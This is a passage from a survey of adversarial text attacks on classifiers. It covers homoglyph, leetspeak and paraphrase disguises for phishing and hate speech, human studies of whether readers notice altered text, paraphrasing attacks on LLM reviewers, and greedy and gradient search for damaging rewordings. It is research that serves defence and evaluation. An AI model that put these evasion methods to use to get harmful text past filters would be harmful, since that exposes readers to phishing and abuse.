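A program can detect changes that no person would notice. One of the voice-recognition systems that Travers and colleagues studied converts each recording into a spectrogram, a chart of its frequencies over time. In that system, the spectrogram of any real sound has a certain mathematical symmetry, and an attacker who alters the spectrogram directly will normally break it. Listeners cannot hear the broken symmetry, but one line of code detected all the attacks of this type. An attacker who knows about the check can get around it, but doing so requires a larger change and more computation.

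Four ways of disguising the phishing email show how much depends on the observer.

| Disguise | Example | Reader with the original | Reader without the original | Detection program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak (digits or symbols for letters) | "Y0ur acc0unt is l0cked" | Overt | Overt | A check for digits inside words catches it |
| Look-alike letters | "Your account is locked", with a Cyrillic "o" | Covert | Covert | A check of character codes catches it |
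| Awkward synonym swaps | "Your chronicle is bolted" | Overt | Overt | A spell checker misses it, but a check for improbable wording may catch it |
| Fluent paraphrase | "We have had to lock your account" | Overt | Covert | Spell checks and character checks both miss it |

Look-alike letters work because a computer identifies characters by number. In Unicode, the standard numbering system, the Latin "o" is 006F and the Cyrillic "o" is 043E. Most fonts draw the two alike, so even a reader comparing both versions sees no difference. A filter that searches for "account" will not find it if one letter is Cyrillic. But a program that checks the character codes will find two alphabets in one word, which is rare in legitimate text. In Travers and colleagues' terms, this attack is covert but not surreptitious.

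Leetspeak and look-alike letters disguise words without changing them, so neither is a paraphrase. The other two disguises do change the wording. One is overt and the other covert to a reader who hasn't seen the original. A paraphrasing attack can therefore be overt or covert, depending on how well the new text reads.

Whether an attack is overt depends on context as well as fluency. Tonni and colleagues mention an attack by Qi and colleagues that rewrites texts in other styles, including that of the Bible. A product review in flawless biblical English would still look strange on a shopping site. Context can also help the attacker, since leetspeak attracts little attention on a forum where everyone writes that way.

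### Does a text attack have to be covert?

Many researchers have assumed that an adversarial attack must be covert. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), for example, states that attacks must be imperceptible, meaning that people should not easily notice them. Asking people whether they notice an attack is slow and expensive, so researchers usually enforce this requirement with automatic checks, such as a limit on the number of changed words or a measure of similarity in meaning. *LLM Whisperer* (2024) instead describes inconspicuousness as one possible goal of an attacker.

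Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that attacks on security systems need not be imperceptible. Someone who posts abuse online wants it to get past the filter and still be understood, and neither aim requires hiding the changes. In one of their examples, a coarse complaint about a toaster, a synonym attack from the research literature replaced "toaster" with "wassailer" and "place" with "topographic", which made the message nonsense. The attack they present as typical of the real world put a space inside the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end, changes that are easy to see but leave the complaint as clear as before.

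Chen and colleagues therefore put three of an attacker's goals first: fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries (test submissions to the detector). Small changes and good writing come second. This ranking applies only to security. Researchers who use altered texts to improve a model's training may have good reason to keep the changes small.

They also built an attack called ROCKET from six simple rules of the kind that ordinary users follow, such as inserting a space into a word, swapping two letters or adding distracting words. On a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, ROCKET had a success rate of 72.4% with about 19 queries per text, while the synonym attack TextFooler had a success rate of 10.4% with about 78. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, reached 85.4% at one of its settings. On spam emails, every attack they tried had a success rate between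 0.0% and 2.2%.

The experiment is good evidence that crude, visible changes can defeat a hate-speech classifier, but it provides little evidence about spam. Success rates also count only the classifier's errors, so they do not measure how readers respond to the altered text.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, take the opposite position for the many systems that interact with people. They argue that an altered text must be valid, meaning people give it the same label as the original, and natural, meaning people believe a human wrote it. In one of their examples, an attack introduced invented names such as "Donald Hobo" into a fake news story. The story got past the detector, but they consider it harmless because the names make it unconvincing.

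The two positions are closer than they first appear. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent, and rank fluency lower only when it conflicts with a more important goal. Dyrmishi and colleagues write that the right criteria depend on the use and the threat. Both groups insist that the text keep its harmful meaning.

The two papers do disagree about hate speech. Dyrmishi and colleagues list it with phishing among the texts that have to deceive human judgement, but their example of hate speech that fails is a text that people no longer find hateful. Chen and colleagues would also count that attack as a failure, because it has lost its meaning, so the example does not show that hate speech has to look natural.

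In most cases, whether an attack can be overt depends on the reader's role in it. Some readers are the attacker's accomplices. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of people watching an illegal stream of a boxing match. These viewers will put up with a cropped picture, or one filmed from a television screen, because they want to see the fight. People who want to buy banned pills online will not be put off by "p1lls". Chen and colleagues are right about these readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues make an exception only for attacks on systems that do not involve or affect people. This is too narrow, because accomplices are people and do not mind visible changes.

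A bystander is someone who is not helping the attacker and whom the attacker is not trying to deceive. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who posts compromising pictures of another person on social media. The pictures can be visibly altered and still do harm, as long as the person is recognisable. An abusive comment can also do harm when it is visibly altered, so Chen and colleagues are usually right about bystanders as well. The exception is a bystander who might intervene. Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who plays a hidden command to a voice assistant while someone else is in the room. The sound has to seem innocent, or that person may stop the attack.

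Moderators who understand an insult can remove it however well it is written, so a visible disguise hurts the attacker only if it draws attention to a comment that no moderator would otherwise have read. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a blog post from the same research project as Dyrmishi and colleagues' paper, argues instead that offensive language that looks altered will not convince moderators.

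Dyrmishi and colleagues are right when the reader is a target whom the attacker needs to persuade. Tonni and colleagues note that cybersecurity courses teach people to look for errors and poor writing in emails, so an awkward paraphrase gives a phishing email away. Fake product reviews also depend on the reader's trust. The target of an insult, however, does not have to believe anything, and the insult still hurts when the change to the text is visible.

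Even a phishing email can differ noticeably from its original, because the recipient never sees the original. It only has to avoid looking suspicious. Travers and colleagues make a similar argument about audio, where they consider imperceptibility unnecessary and hard to achieve. They add that an imperceptible change always produces a plausible recording. This is reasonable for attacks that start from a genuine voice recording, but an imperceptible change to an implausible phishing email leaves it implausible.

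The reader's role also affects whether paraphrasing is worth the attacker's effort. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, argue that paraphrasing is less realistic than changing characters in settings such as social media. This is plausible where readers accept misspellings, which take no skill to produce. An attacker who needs the reader's trust has more reason to paraphrase. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* notes that the research it describes predates the recent surge in large language models, whose fluent text may look far less suspicious. If fluent rewording takes the attacker almost no effort, fluency conflicts less with the goals that Chen and colleagues put first.

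## Whether readers notice paraphrased text

Designers of synonym attacks have rarely asked many readers whether the altered text reads like ordinary writing. Of the 16 earlier studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, three used no human judges and eight used two to six. Three groups have tested this more thoroughly, all with attacks that change characters or words.

### Synonym swaps that change the meaning

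Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which they call GeneticAttack. For each attack on each review collection, they drew 100 altered texts that had misled a classifier and collected ten ratings of each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers saw the original beside the altered text, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the changes preserved the original meaning. The required average was 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

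The wording of the question affects how people rate paraphrases. Earlier studies often asked how "similar" the two texts were, and people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. In one example, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from favourable to unfavourable, but a person might well change their judgement too, in which case the new label is correct.

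A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates".

Morris and colleagues showed workers a mix of genuine film reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler, and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. The reviews averaged about 20 words, and the workers never saw the two versions side by side. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They judged 57.0% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the genuine ones to be altered, a difference of 0.38, which is the quantity Fenaux and Kerschbaum call ζ. TextFooler is therefore neither reliably covert nor reliably overt, since workers judged its reviews to be real 43% of the time.

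### What stricter constraints do to success rates

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's constraints to match human judgement. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. They also required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and altered passages, and added the grammar checker. They based both thresholds on surveys in which people judged whether changes kept the meaning.

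The altered texts improved, but the attack now rarely worked. The texts' average scores for meaning were 4.06, 3.94 and 4.18 on three collections of reviews, and workers sorting real film reviews from altered ones were right only 58.8% of the time, which makes ζ about 0.18. Every target was BERT, a widely used language model, trained further for the task. In the last two rows of the table, the task was to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other.

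| Test data | Success rate of TextFooler | With all the stricter constraints | Without the word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

The last column shows that the limit on word similarity reduced the attack's success the most. When the researchers removed that limit and kept the other two constraints, most of the attack's success came back. Removing the grammar checker instead raised the success rates by less than two percentage points. Much of TextFooler's success had come from replacing words with only loosely related ones.

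A published success rate of 90% therefore means that, for 90% of the texts, the attack found a version that the classifier got wrong and that passed the attack's own automatic checks. The rate does not measure how many of those versions a person would accept as having the same meaning. Whether the meaning is preserved matters even to an attacker who doesn't mind visible changes but needs to get the same message across.

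The lower rates are also inaccurate, because a strict threshold discards some good replacements along with the bad. An attacker with better judgement about words might succeed more often. A more thorough search helps little. With the same strict constraints, GeneticAttack's search method raised the success rate on short film reviews from 10.6% to 12.0%, but it needed about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27. Morris and colleagues concluded that models are fairly robust to the synonym attacks of the time if the altered texts must keep their meaning and grammar. They left open how robust BERT would be to full paraphrases that met the same standard.

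### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine word-based attacks on reviews of films and services. Their 378 participants, about half paid and half volunteers, judged more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words. In the first part of the questionnaire, each person read five altered and five original texts, one at a time. They decided whether each review was favourable, whether its meaning was clear, and whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. In later parts, they tried to pick out the altered words and compared altered texts with their originals.

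Participants gave 88.8% of the original texts the correct label but only 71.9% of the altered ones. They suspected changes in 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals, so ζ is 0.39, almost the same as in the earlier experiment. In the altered texts that they suspected, they found 45% of the changed words. When the researchers told them how many words to look for, they found 52%.

The averages conceal large differences between attacks, as these four show.

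| Attack | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected alteration |
|---|---|---|
| FGA, a faster version of GeneticAttack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |

BAE's texts are among those that readers find less suspicious, but readers gave them the correct label only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. BAE uses a language model to choose words that fit the context, and a word that fits can still reverse a review's meaning. Replacing "moving" with "dull" in "the film was moving", for example, leaves a natural sentence with the opposite opinion. A low rate of suspicion doesn't make a paraphrasing attack successful if the attack has changed the meaning of the text.

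Readers flagged 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, compared with 25.5% of those they found very clear. Suspicion also rose with the number of altered words. People with professional proficiency in English were better at detecting altered texts (64.6%) than native speakers or people with limited proficiency, who scored between 54% and 58%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that readers were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammatical errors. This finding is doubtful because the analysis may have reversed the answers. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors, but the results would make more sense if "yes" had been counted as an error. BERTAttack, for example, has the lowest error rate of the nine attacks when readers saw its texts alone but the highest when they compared them with the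 originals. For CLARE, another of the nine, the reverse is true.

Changes may also be easier to find in short reviews than in longer documents. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) describes a test in which people with academic writing experience tried to find which paragraph of a research paper an attack had changed. Synonym swaps were hard to detect even for readers who knew that the paper contained an attack.

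### Degrees of suspicion

Tonni and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate sentences from film reviews on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the sentence and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Unlike a yes-or-no question, this scale distinguishes slight doubt from firm conviction. They collected 3,715 ratings of original sentences and of versions produced by four attacks. Three of the attacks replace words, and the fourth, by Pruthi and colleagues, introduces typing errors. The last column of the table concerns a program that predicts the ratings.

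| Text | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 | Correlation of predicted and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% | 0.50 |
| Alzantot and colleagues' attack | 2.23 | 21% | 0.22 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 0.37 |
| Typing errors | 2.55 | 30% | 0.49 |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 0.15 |

All four averages are below the midpoint of 3, so raters leaned towards thinking the altered sentences were untouched. For TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, the differences from the originals' ratings narrowly missed statistical significance.

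These readers suspected 27% of the altered sentences if only ratings of 4 or 5 count as suspicion, and 71% if any rating above 1 counts. Tonni and colleagues consider the second figure closer to the 60.3% in the earlier study. But under the second definition, the readers also suspected 61% of the original sentences. Under either definition, ζ is only 0.10, about a quarter of its value in the two earlier experiments.

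The contrast is greater still for TextFooler alone. Its ζ is 0.38 in the first experiment, 0.40 in the second and 0.04 in the third, although all three used short film reviews (the second along with other kinds). Tonni and colleagues also rank BAE as more suspicious than TextFooler, the opposite of the earlier order, and they are not sure why. Raters' expectations about how many sentences were altered do not seem to be the reason. When the researchers told raters in a smaller survey that altered sentences outnumbered originals, the average rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the originals still had the lowest average, and BAE and the typing errors the highest.

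Individual readers also disagree with each other. Three paid workers rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same rating to only 43. Three of the researchers' colleagues, all native English speakers, disagreed slightly more than the paid workers did, so carelessness is probably not the main cause. Any single figure for how noticeable an attack is should therefore be treated as a rough estimate.

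Tonni and colleagues also compared their ratings with 11 automatic measures of similarity to the original and found almost no relationship, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.02. The altered sentences were all very similar to their originals, so the similarity scores varied little. Tightening the similarity limits did reduce suspicion in the experiment by Morris and colleagues. But among texts that have already passed an attack's checks, similarity poorly predicts which ones a reader will question.

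The prediction program predicted human ratings better, though still not very well, with a correlation of 0.515, where 1 would be perfect. It combined a version of BERT with a second model that used 322 numerical features, including a suspicion score from GPT-4. It did worst on BAE, the attack that people found most suspicious.

Even so, an attacker could use such a program. Tonni and colleagues added it to TextFooler as a further constraint and compared 23 of the resulting texts with ordinary TextFooler versions of the same sentences. In 18 of the 23 pairs, a majority of five judges thought the new version was more likely to be human-written, and the average suspicion rating fell from 2.61 to 2.26. The test was small and used only sentences for which the ordinary attack had produced a suspicious result.

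### Full paraphrases

None of these three groups tested whole sentences rewritten by a paraphrasing system. Tonni and colleagues left such attacks out because few existed, the TextAttack library did not include them, and some, such as rewriting a review in biblical style, did not suit the situations they had in mind. They thought paraphrases might look more human, but noted that one phrase-level attack from 2022 produced text that was less grammatical than human writing. Lei and colleagues did ask people to check the output of their joint sentence and word attack.

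The most direct evidence on full paraphrase comes from plagiarism research. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022), in *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, asked 50 people whether paragraphs from scientific papers, student theses and Wikipedia were original or machine-paraphrased. Nobody saw a paragraph together with its paraphrase. Accuracy was 82% for SpinnerChief, a commercial tool that swaps in synonyms, and 67% for replacements chosen by BERT. When larger language models rewrote the text, accuracy was 56% for T5 and 53% for GPT-3, hardly better than guessing. If the readers saw equal numbers of originals and paraphrases, ζ was about 0.64 for SpinnerChief and 0.06 for GPT-3.

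A second group of 55 people rated the text's quality from 1 to 5. They rated GPT-3's paraphrases nearly as clear as the originals (3.92 against 3.98) but less fluent (3.60 against 4.21). Readers apparently could not use that difference in fluency to tell whether a given paragraph had been paraphrased.

The experiment suggests that readers accept a rewritten sentence more easily than one with a few odd words, even though the rewritten sentence shares fewer words with the original. However, Wahle and colleagues selected paraphrases that kept the meaning and changed the wording, without trying to make a classifier err. An attacker has to choose among paraphrases that mislead the classifier, and those may read worse.

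GPT-3 is also an old model. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), a thesis by the researcher who led the experiment, describes GPT-3 as relatively rudimentary by today's standards. Newer models write more fluently, but many readers have since learned to recognise their style. Two recent experiments support different conclusions.

In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers did little better than chance at telling which posts AI had altered. They flagged 38.7% of the posts that a model had only refined and 44.6% of those it had refined under instructions not to sound like AI. The amount a post had changed made no difference, but the choice of model did. This may be because readers who never see the original cannot judge how much it has changed and react instead to the model's stylistic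 habits.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that five people who often use language models for writing could reliably recognise paraphrased AI text. They read 30 human-written articles and 30 that GPT-4o had written and then paraphrased, and their majority vote was right on all 60. Individually, they caught between 86.7% and 100% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged at most 10% of the human ones. Four people with little experience of such models read a set of articles without paraphrasing, and flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones.

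AI wrote these articles before they were paraphrased, so the readers could use signs that survived the paraphrase, such as words that AI uses often and vague, optimistic endings. The result applies directly to someone who paraphrases an AI-written essay to get it past a detector. It applies less to an email that a person wrote and a model reworded, since the structure and ideas are still the person's.

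Other recent studies tested real attacks but asked about quality or meaning. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had language models reword the abstracts of research papers to get higher scores from AI reviewers. Three doctoral students rated 64 of the abstracts from 0 to 2. The average ratings were 1.7 to 1.8 for sameness of meaning and 1.6 to 1.8 for naturalness, about the same as for ordinary paraphrases. Searching for wording that misled the reviewer seems to have reduced quality very little, though only three people judged it. The AI reviewers gave scores instead of labels, so this attack is closely related to an attack on a classifier but not identical to one.

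In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier that labels personal stories as true or made up. People and the language model Llama 3.3 both rewrote stories to change the label. A separate group of 349 people then rated how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the original story. Llama's rewrites were rated as highly as the originals, so the researchers kept all of them, but they excluded the 70 lowest-rated of the 293 human rewrites. Llama's rewrites made invented stories pass as true 90.6% of the time.

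The synonym attacks, by contrast, succeeded far less often once their texts had to keep the meaning. But the check on whether the model's rewrites kept the meaning was much weaker. A rewrite can drop many details and still follow from a three-sentence summary. One of the model's versions of a story about a morning with a niece leaves out the time of day and the decision to forget about dieting. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) notes that language models often remove references when asked to improve a scientific text. A side-by-side comparison like the one in the synonym experiments would detect such losses.

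Readers may even prefer the reworded text. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred abstracts that a language model had edited, compared with 27–28% each for abstracts written entirely by people or entirely by a model. This suggests that rewording need not make a text look damaged, as clumsy synonym swaps do, although preferring a text is not the same as judging whether it has been tampered with.

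Repeating the experiment that Morris and colleagues ran for synonyms, but with full paraphrases, would settle the matter. Readers would see single texts, some untouched and some reworded until a classifier got them wrong, and judge which had been tampered with. This differs from judging whether AI was involved, as readers did in the LinkedIn study. A reader may recognise a model's style in a work email without suspecting anything, because many honest people use such models to tidy their writing.

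All the detection experiments also told people to look for something. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* points out that nothing in an ordinary feed prompts readers to wonder whether AI altered a post, so its detection rate is probably an upper limit. The same applies to a phishing email that arrives among fifty others.

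## How an attack searches for a damaging paraphrase

Many rewordings of a text don't change the classifier's answer, so an attacker has to search for one that does. Lei and colleagues treat this search as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the permitted rewording that makes the classifier assign the highest probability to a chosen wrong label.

### The optimisation problem

A text is a list of $n$ units, $\mathbf{x}=[x_1,\dots,x_n]$, which may be words or whole sentences. Each unit has up to $k$ options, namely the original and at most $k-1$ replacements. A list of numbers $\mathbf{l}$ records which option the attacker picks for each unit, with 0 for the original. In Lei and colleagues' illustration, the text is "I like to eat lunch in this cafe" and the list $[0,2,0,1,2,0,0,3]$ turns it into "I love to have brunch in this eatery". (Brunch is not quite lunch, so even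 this small example changes the meaning a little.)

If at most $m$ units may change, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\mathbf{l}}\; C_y\big(T_{\mathbf{l}}(\mathbf{x})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\mathbf{l}\|_0\le m.$$

Here $T_{\mathbf{l}}(\mathbf{x})$ is the reworded text, $C_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label $y$, and $\|\mathbf{l}\|_0$ is the number of changed units. The attacker has to decide both which units to change and what to put in their place. Lei and colleagues separate the two decisions with a function of the set $S$ of positions that the attacker may change:

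$$f(S)=\max_{\operatorname{supp}(\mathbf{l})\subseteq S} C_y\big(T_{\mathbf{l}}(\mathbf{x})\big).$$

The support, $\operatorname{supp}(\mathbf{l})$, is the set of positions that $\mathbf{l}$ changes. The value $f(S)$ is the highest probability of the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only positions in $S$. Adding a position to $S$ never lowers $f$, because the attacker can leave that word unchanged. The attacker's task is to find the set of at most $m$ positions with the highest $f(S)$.

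An attack can try every possible combination of replacements only when the text is very short. According to Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, a text of $W$ words with $T$ replacements for each has $(T+1)^W-1$ altered versions. A 20-word text with four replacements per word has $5^{20}$, or about $9.5\times10^{13}$, versions, counting the original. A program that checked a thousand a second would need about 3,000 years. Allowing at most four changes cuts the number to about 1.3 million, but a 100-word review with 15 replacements per word and up to 20 changes has more than $10^{40}$ versions.

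Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best rewording is NP-hard in general, so a fast method that worked in every case would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Their proof uses one of these, the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. They construct an artificial case in which keeping a word adds a number and replacing it adds nothing, so finding the best rewording solves the subset sum problem. The result doesn't protect a classifier much, since an attacker doesn't need the best rewording if a worse one also changes the label.

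### Greedy search and its guarantee

Greedy search starts from the original text, tries every permitted single change, keeps the one that raises the wrong label's probability most, and repeats. For a 20-word text with four possible replacements per word, four rounds take about 300 queries to the classifier.

Greedy search finds the best set of replacements for a naive Bayes filter like the one in the watches example, because each replacement lowers the score by a fixed amount. In a neural network, the effect of one replacement depends on the others, so greedy search can select a poor set.

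It cannot choose very badly if $f$ is submodular, which means that changes have diminishing returns. For any set $S$ contained in a larger set $T$, and any position $i$ outside both,

$$f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\;\ge\;f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T).$$

A change is then worth at least as much early in the attack as later. *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978) gives the classic result that greedy search on such functions achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible gain.

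Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026) give a short proof in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*. At any point in the search, the current value differs from the best value that $m$ changes could reach by some gap. Adding the missing changes from the best set would close this gap. Because returns diminish, the separate gains from those changes add up to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them closes at least $1/m$ of it. Greedy search takes the most useful change available, so it closes at least as much. After $m$ rounds, at most $(1-1/m)^m$ of the original gap remains, which is always less than $1/e$, or about 37%.

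Greedy search can miss the best answer. Suppose an attacker may change any two of three positions, a, b and c.

| Positions open to change | Highest probability of the wrong label |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| a | 0.40 |
| b | 0.38 |
| c | 0.36 |
| a and b | 0.50 |
| a and c | 0.55 |
| b and c | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.62 |

Greedy search takes a, the best single change, and then c, because a and c together score 0.55, while a and b score 0.50. The best pair is b and c, with 0.60. The original text scores 0.10, so greedy search gains 0.45 out of a possible 0.50, or 90%. The theorem guarantees only $1-(1-1/2)^2$, or 75%, when $m=2$. These scores do have diminishing returns. Changing c adds 0.26 to the original text, 0.15 after a, and 0.12 after a and b. Greedy search misses the best pair because changing a duplicates much of what changing b and c would achieve.

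Beam search would have found the better pair. If it keeps the two best texts at each step, it keeps both a and b after the first round, and extending b leads to 0.60. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses this method to avoid the unnecessary word changes that greedy attacks can make. The attack collects several texts that mislead the classifier and picks the one closest in meaning to the original.

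The 63% guarantee applies to the gain in probability, but an attack succeeds only if the probability crosses a threshold. If the classifier assigned the wrong label only above 0.58, greedy search would fail in this example although a successful pair existed. The theorem can also help a defender. Suppose that $f$ is submodular and a full greedy search raises the probability only from 0.10 to 0.30. The best possible gain is then at most $0.20/0.63$, or about 0.32, so no permitted combination can raise the probability to 0.50. This would prove the text safe only against attacks that use the same list of replacements and the same limit on changes.

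### Where the proof stops

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity, a form of diminishing returns, for two simplified neural networks. One is a convolutional network, which slides a set of filters over short windows of words. The network takes each filter's highest value anywhere in the text and adds these values up with fixed weights. If a filter's highest value is 2, a replacement that scores 5 raises it by 3. If an earlier replacement has already raised the highest value to 4, the same replacement raises it by only 1. The weighted sum also has diminishing returns as long as no weight is negative.

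The theorem also requires windows that do not overlap, and it considers only replacements that do not lower any filter's value in their window. It leaves out the final softmax step, which converts scores into probabilities. With two labels, raising a score from −4 to −2 moves the probability from 0.02 to 0.12, and raising it from −2 to 0 moves it from 0.12 to 0.50. Equal increases in the score raise the probability by growing amounts while the wrong label is still unlikely, as it is at the start of every attack. Greedy search would pick the same words with or without the softmax step, but the 63% guarantee applies to the score, not the probability.

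The other network is recurrent, meaning it reads the text word by word and carries a summary forward. The theorem assumes that this summary is a single number, that the weights that carry it forward and produce the output are positive, and that the function applied at each step flattens out as its input grows. A word then has less effect once other words have pushed in the same direction.

Neither theorem covers transformers such as BERT. They also don't cover the recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked, because it carried 512 numbers forward instead of one.

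In *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks with and without the positive-weight condition on records of computer intrusions and on patients' medical histories. The condition reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 88.7% on the intrusion records, but by less than half a percentage point on the medical data. It also made the networks easier to attack. A developer who wanted an accurate and robust classifier would therefore have little reason to build one that meets the theorem's condition.

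Without submodularity, greedy search can do very badly. Suppose that changing a or b alone has no effect, but changing both raises the probability to 0.90. If changing a third word has a small effect by itself, greedy search picks that word first, and with only two changes allowed it can no longer change both a and b. A weaker guarantee, $1-e^{-\gamma}$, holds for functions that are only roughly submodular, and Wang and colleagues apply it to more general recurrent networks. Here $\gamma$ is the smallest ratio of the total gain from making a group of changes separately to the gain from making them together. The guarantee is 63% if $\gamma$ is 1 and 39% if it is 0.5. In the example above, $\gamma$ is 0, so the guarantee is also 0.

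For transformers the evidence is experimental. Yoo and colleagues compared search methods on BERT while keeping the permitted replacements the same. These are their results for Yelp reviews with synonyms from WordNet:

| Search method | Success rate | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, keeping 8 texts | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 |
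| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 |
| Fixed order, largest gradient first | 53.7% | 94 |
| Fixed order, random | 53.9% | 118 |

The genetic algorithm, from Alzantot and colleagues, keeps 60 altered texts, changes a word in each, and combines parts of the more successful ones. Particle swarm optimisation also keeps 60 texts but mixes each with the best versions found so far. The attacks in the last two rows go through the words once in a fixed order, replace each with its most damaging substitute, and stop when the label changes.

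On Yelp, greedy search came within about four percentage points of beam search's success rate with each source of replacements the researchers used, and it needed roughly a sixth of the queries. Nobody knows how many of the remaining reviews a perfect search could have led the classifier to mislabel. The source of the replacements, together with the checks used with it, affected success far more than the choice between the two searches. Greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of reviews with neighbours from an embedding space and on 93.2% with words from HowNet, another lexical database. Researchers are still developing new search methods. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a genetic algorithm that chooses which words to replace as part of the search, whereas an earlier genetic attack ranked them beforehand.

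### Using gradients to choose the words

Greedy search spends most of its queries on words that turn out not to matter. An attacker with white-box access can use the gradient to skip them. For each word $i$, Lei and colleagues compute

$$p_i=\big\|\nabla_i C_y\big\|_2,$$

the length of the gradient with respect to that word's embedding. A large value means that the wrong label's probability is sensitive to small changes in the numbers that represent the word. The attack selects the five words with the largest values, tries every combination of their replacements, and keeps the best. With five options per word, one round covers up to 3,125 texts. It then computes new gradients and repeats. Because it tries combinations, it can find two changes that work only together, provided both words are among the five.

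The attacker could also use the gradient to choose the replacements. If the classifier's response were linear, each replacement would have a fixed value and the attacker could take the $m$ best. Gong and colleagues proposed an attack of this kind in 2018. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, and two synonyms may lie far apart in the embedding space. Lei and colleagues compared the methods on a convolutional classifier, using the same replacements and changing at most 20% of the words.

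| Method | News | Spam | Yelp | Seconds (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient chooses words and replacements | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% | 0.21 |
| Greedy search | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% | 1.46 |
| Gradient chooses words, search chooses replacements | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% | 0.31 |

The combined method was more successful than greedy search and about four to five times as fast. Part of its lead may come from the 5% dropout in the tested classifier, which switched off random parts of the network, so the same text could get slightly different scores on different runs. Lei and colleagues observe that this noise can hide the effect of one new word, while the effect of five stands out.

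Changing several units at once can also alter more of them than necessary. When Wang and colleagues ran this method on intrusion records of 20 steps each, with four candidate steps per round, it changed 3.23 steps on average. Full greedy search needed only one, though it had up to an hour per record and the faster method had a minute. In a text, each unnecessary change makes a reader more likely to notice something wrong.

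The gradient is also only a modest guide to which words matter. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on BERT with film and Yelp reviews, taking words in order of gradient raised the success rate by at most eight percentage points over random order, and sometimes not at all. With HowNet's replacements on Yelp, the gradient order succeeded on 77.6% of reviews. Ordering words by how much the score changed when each was masked succeeded on 92.3%, but used about twice as many queries. The gradient's help is probably limited because a classifier may be sensitive to a word even when no available synonym moves the score in the direction the attacker wants. These attacks could continue until they had tried every word, though, and order matters more when the attacker may change only a few.

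### Sentences first, then words

Lei and colleagues' full attack rewords sentences before it touches single words. It has four steps:

1. A paraphrase model produces up to 15 versions of each sentence. The attack discards any whose similarity to the original is below 0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical. The measure depends on how far the words of one sentence must travel in the embedding space to become those of the other.
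2. Greedy search replaces whole sentences, up to 20% of them in news articles and Yelp reviews and up to 60% in emails. It stops if the wrong label's probability reaches 0.7.
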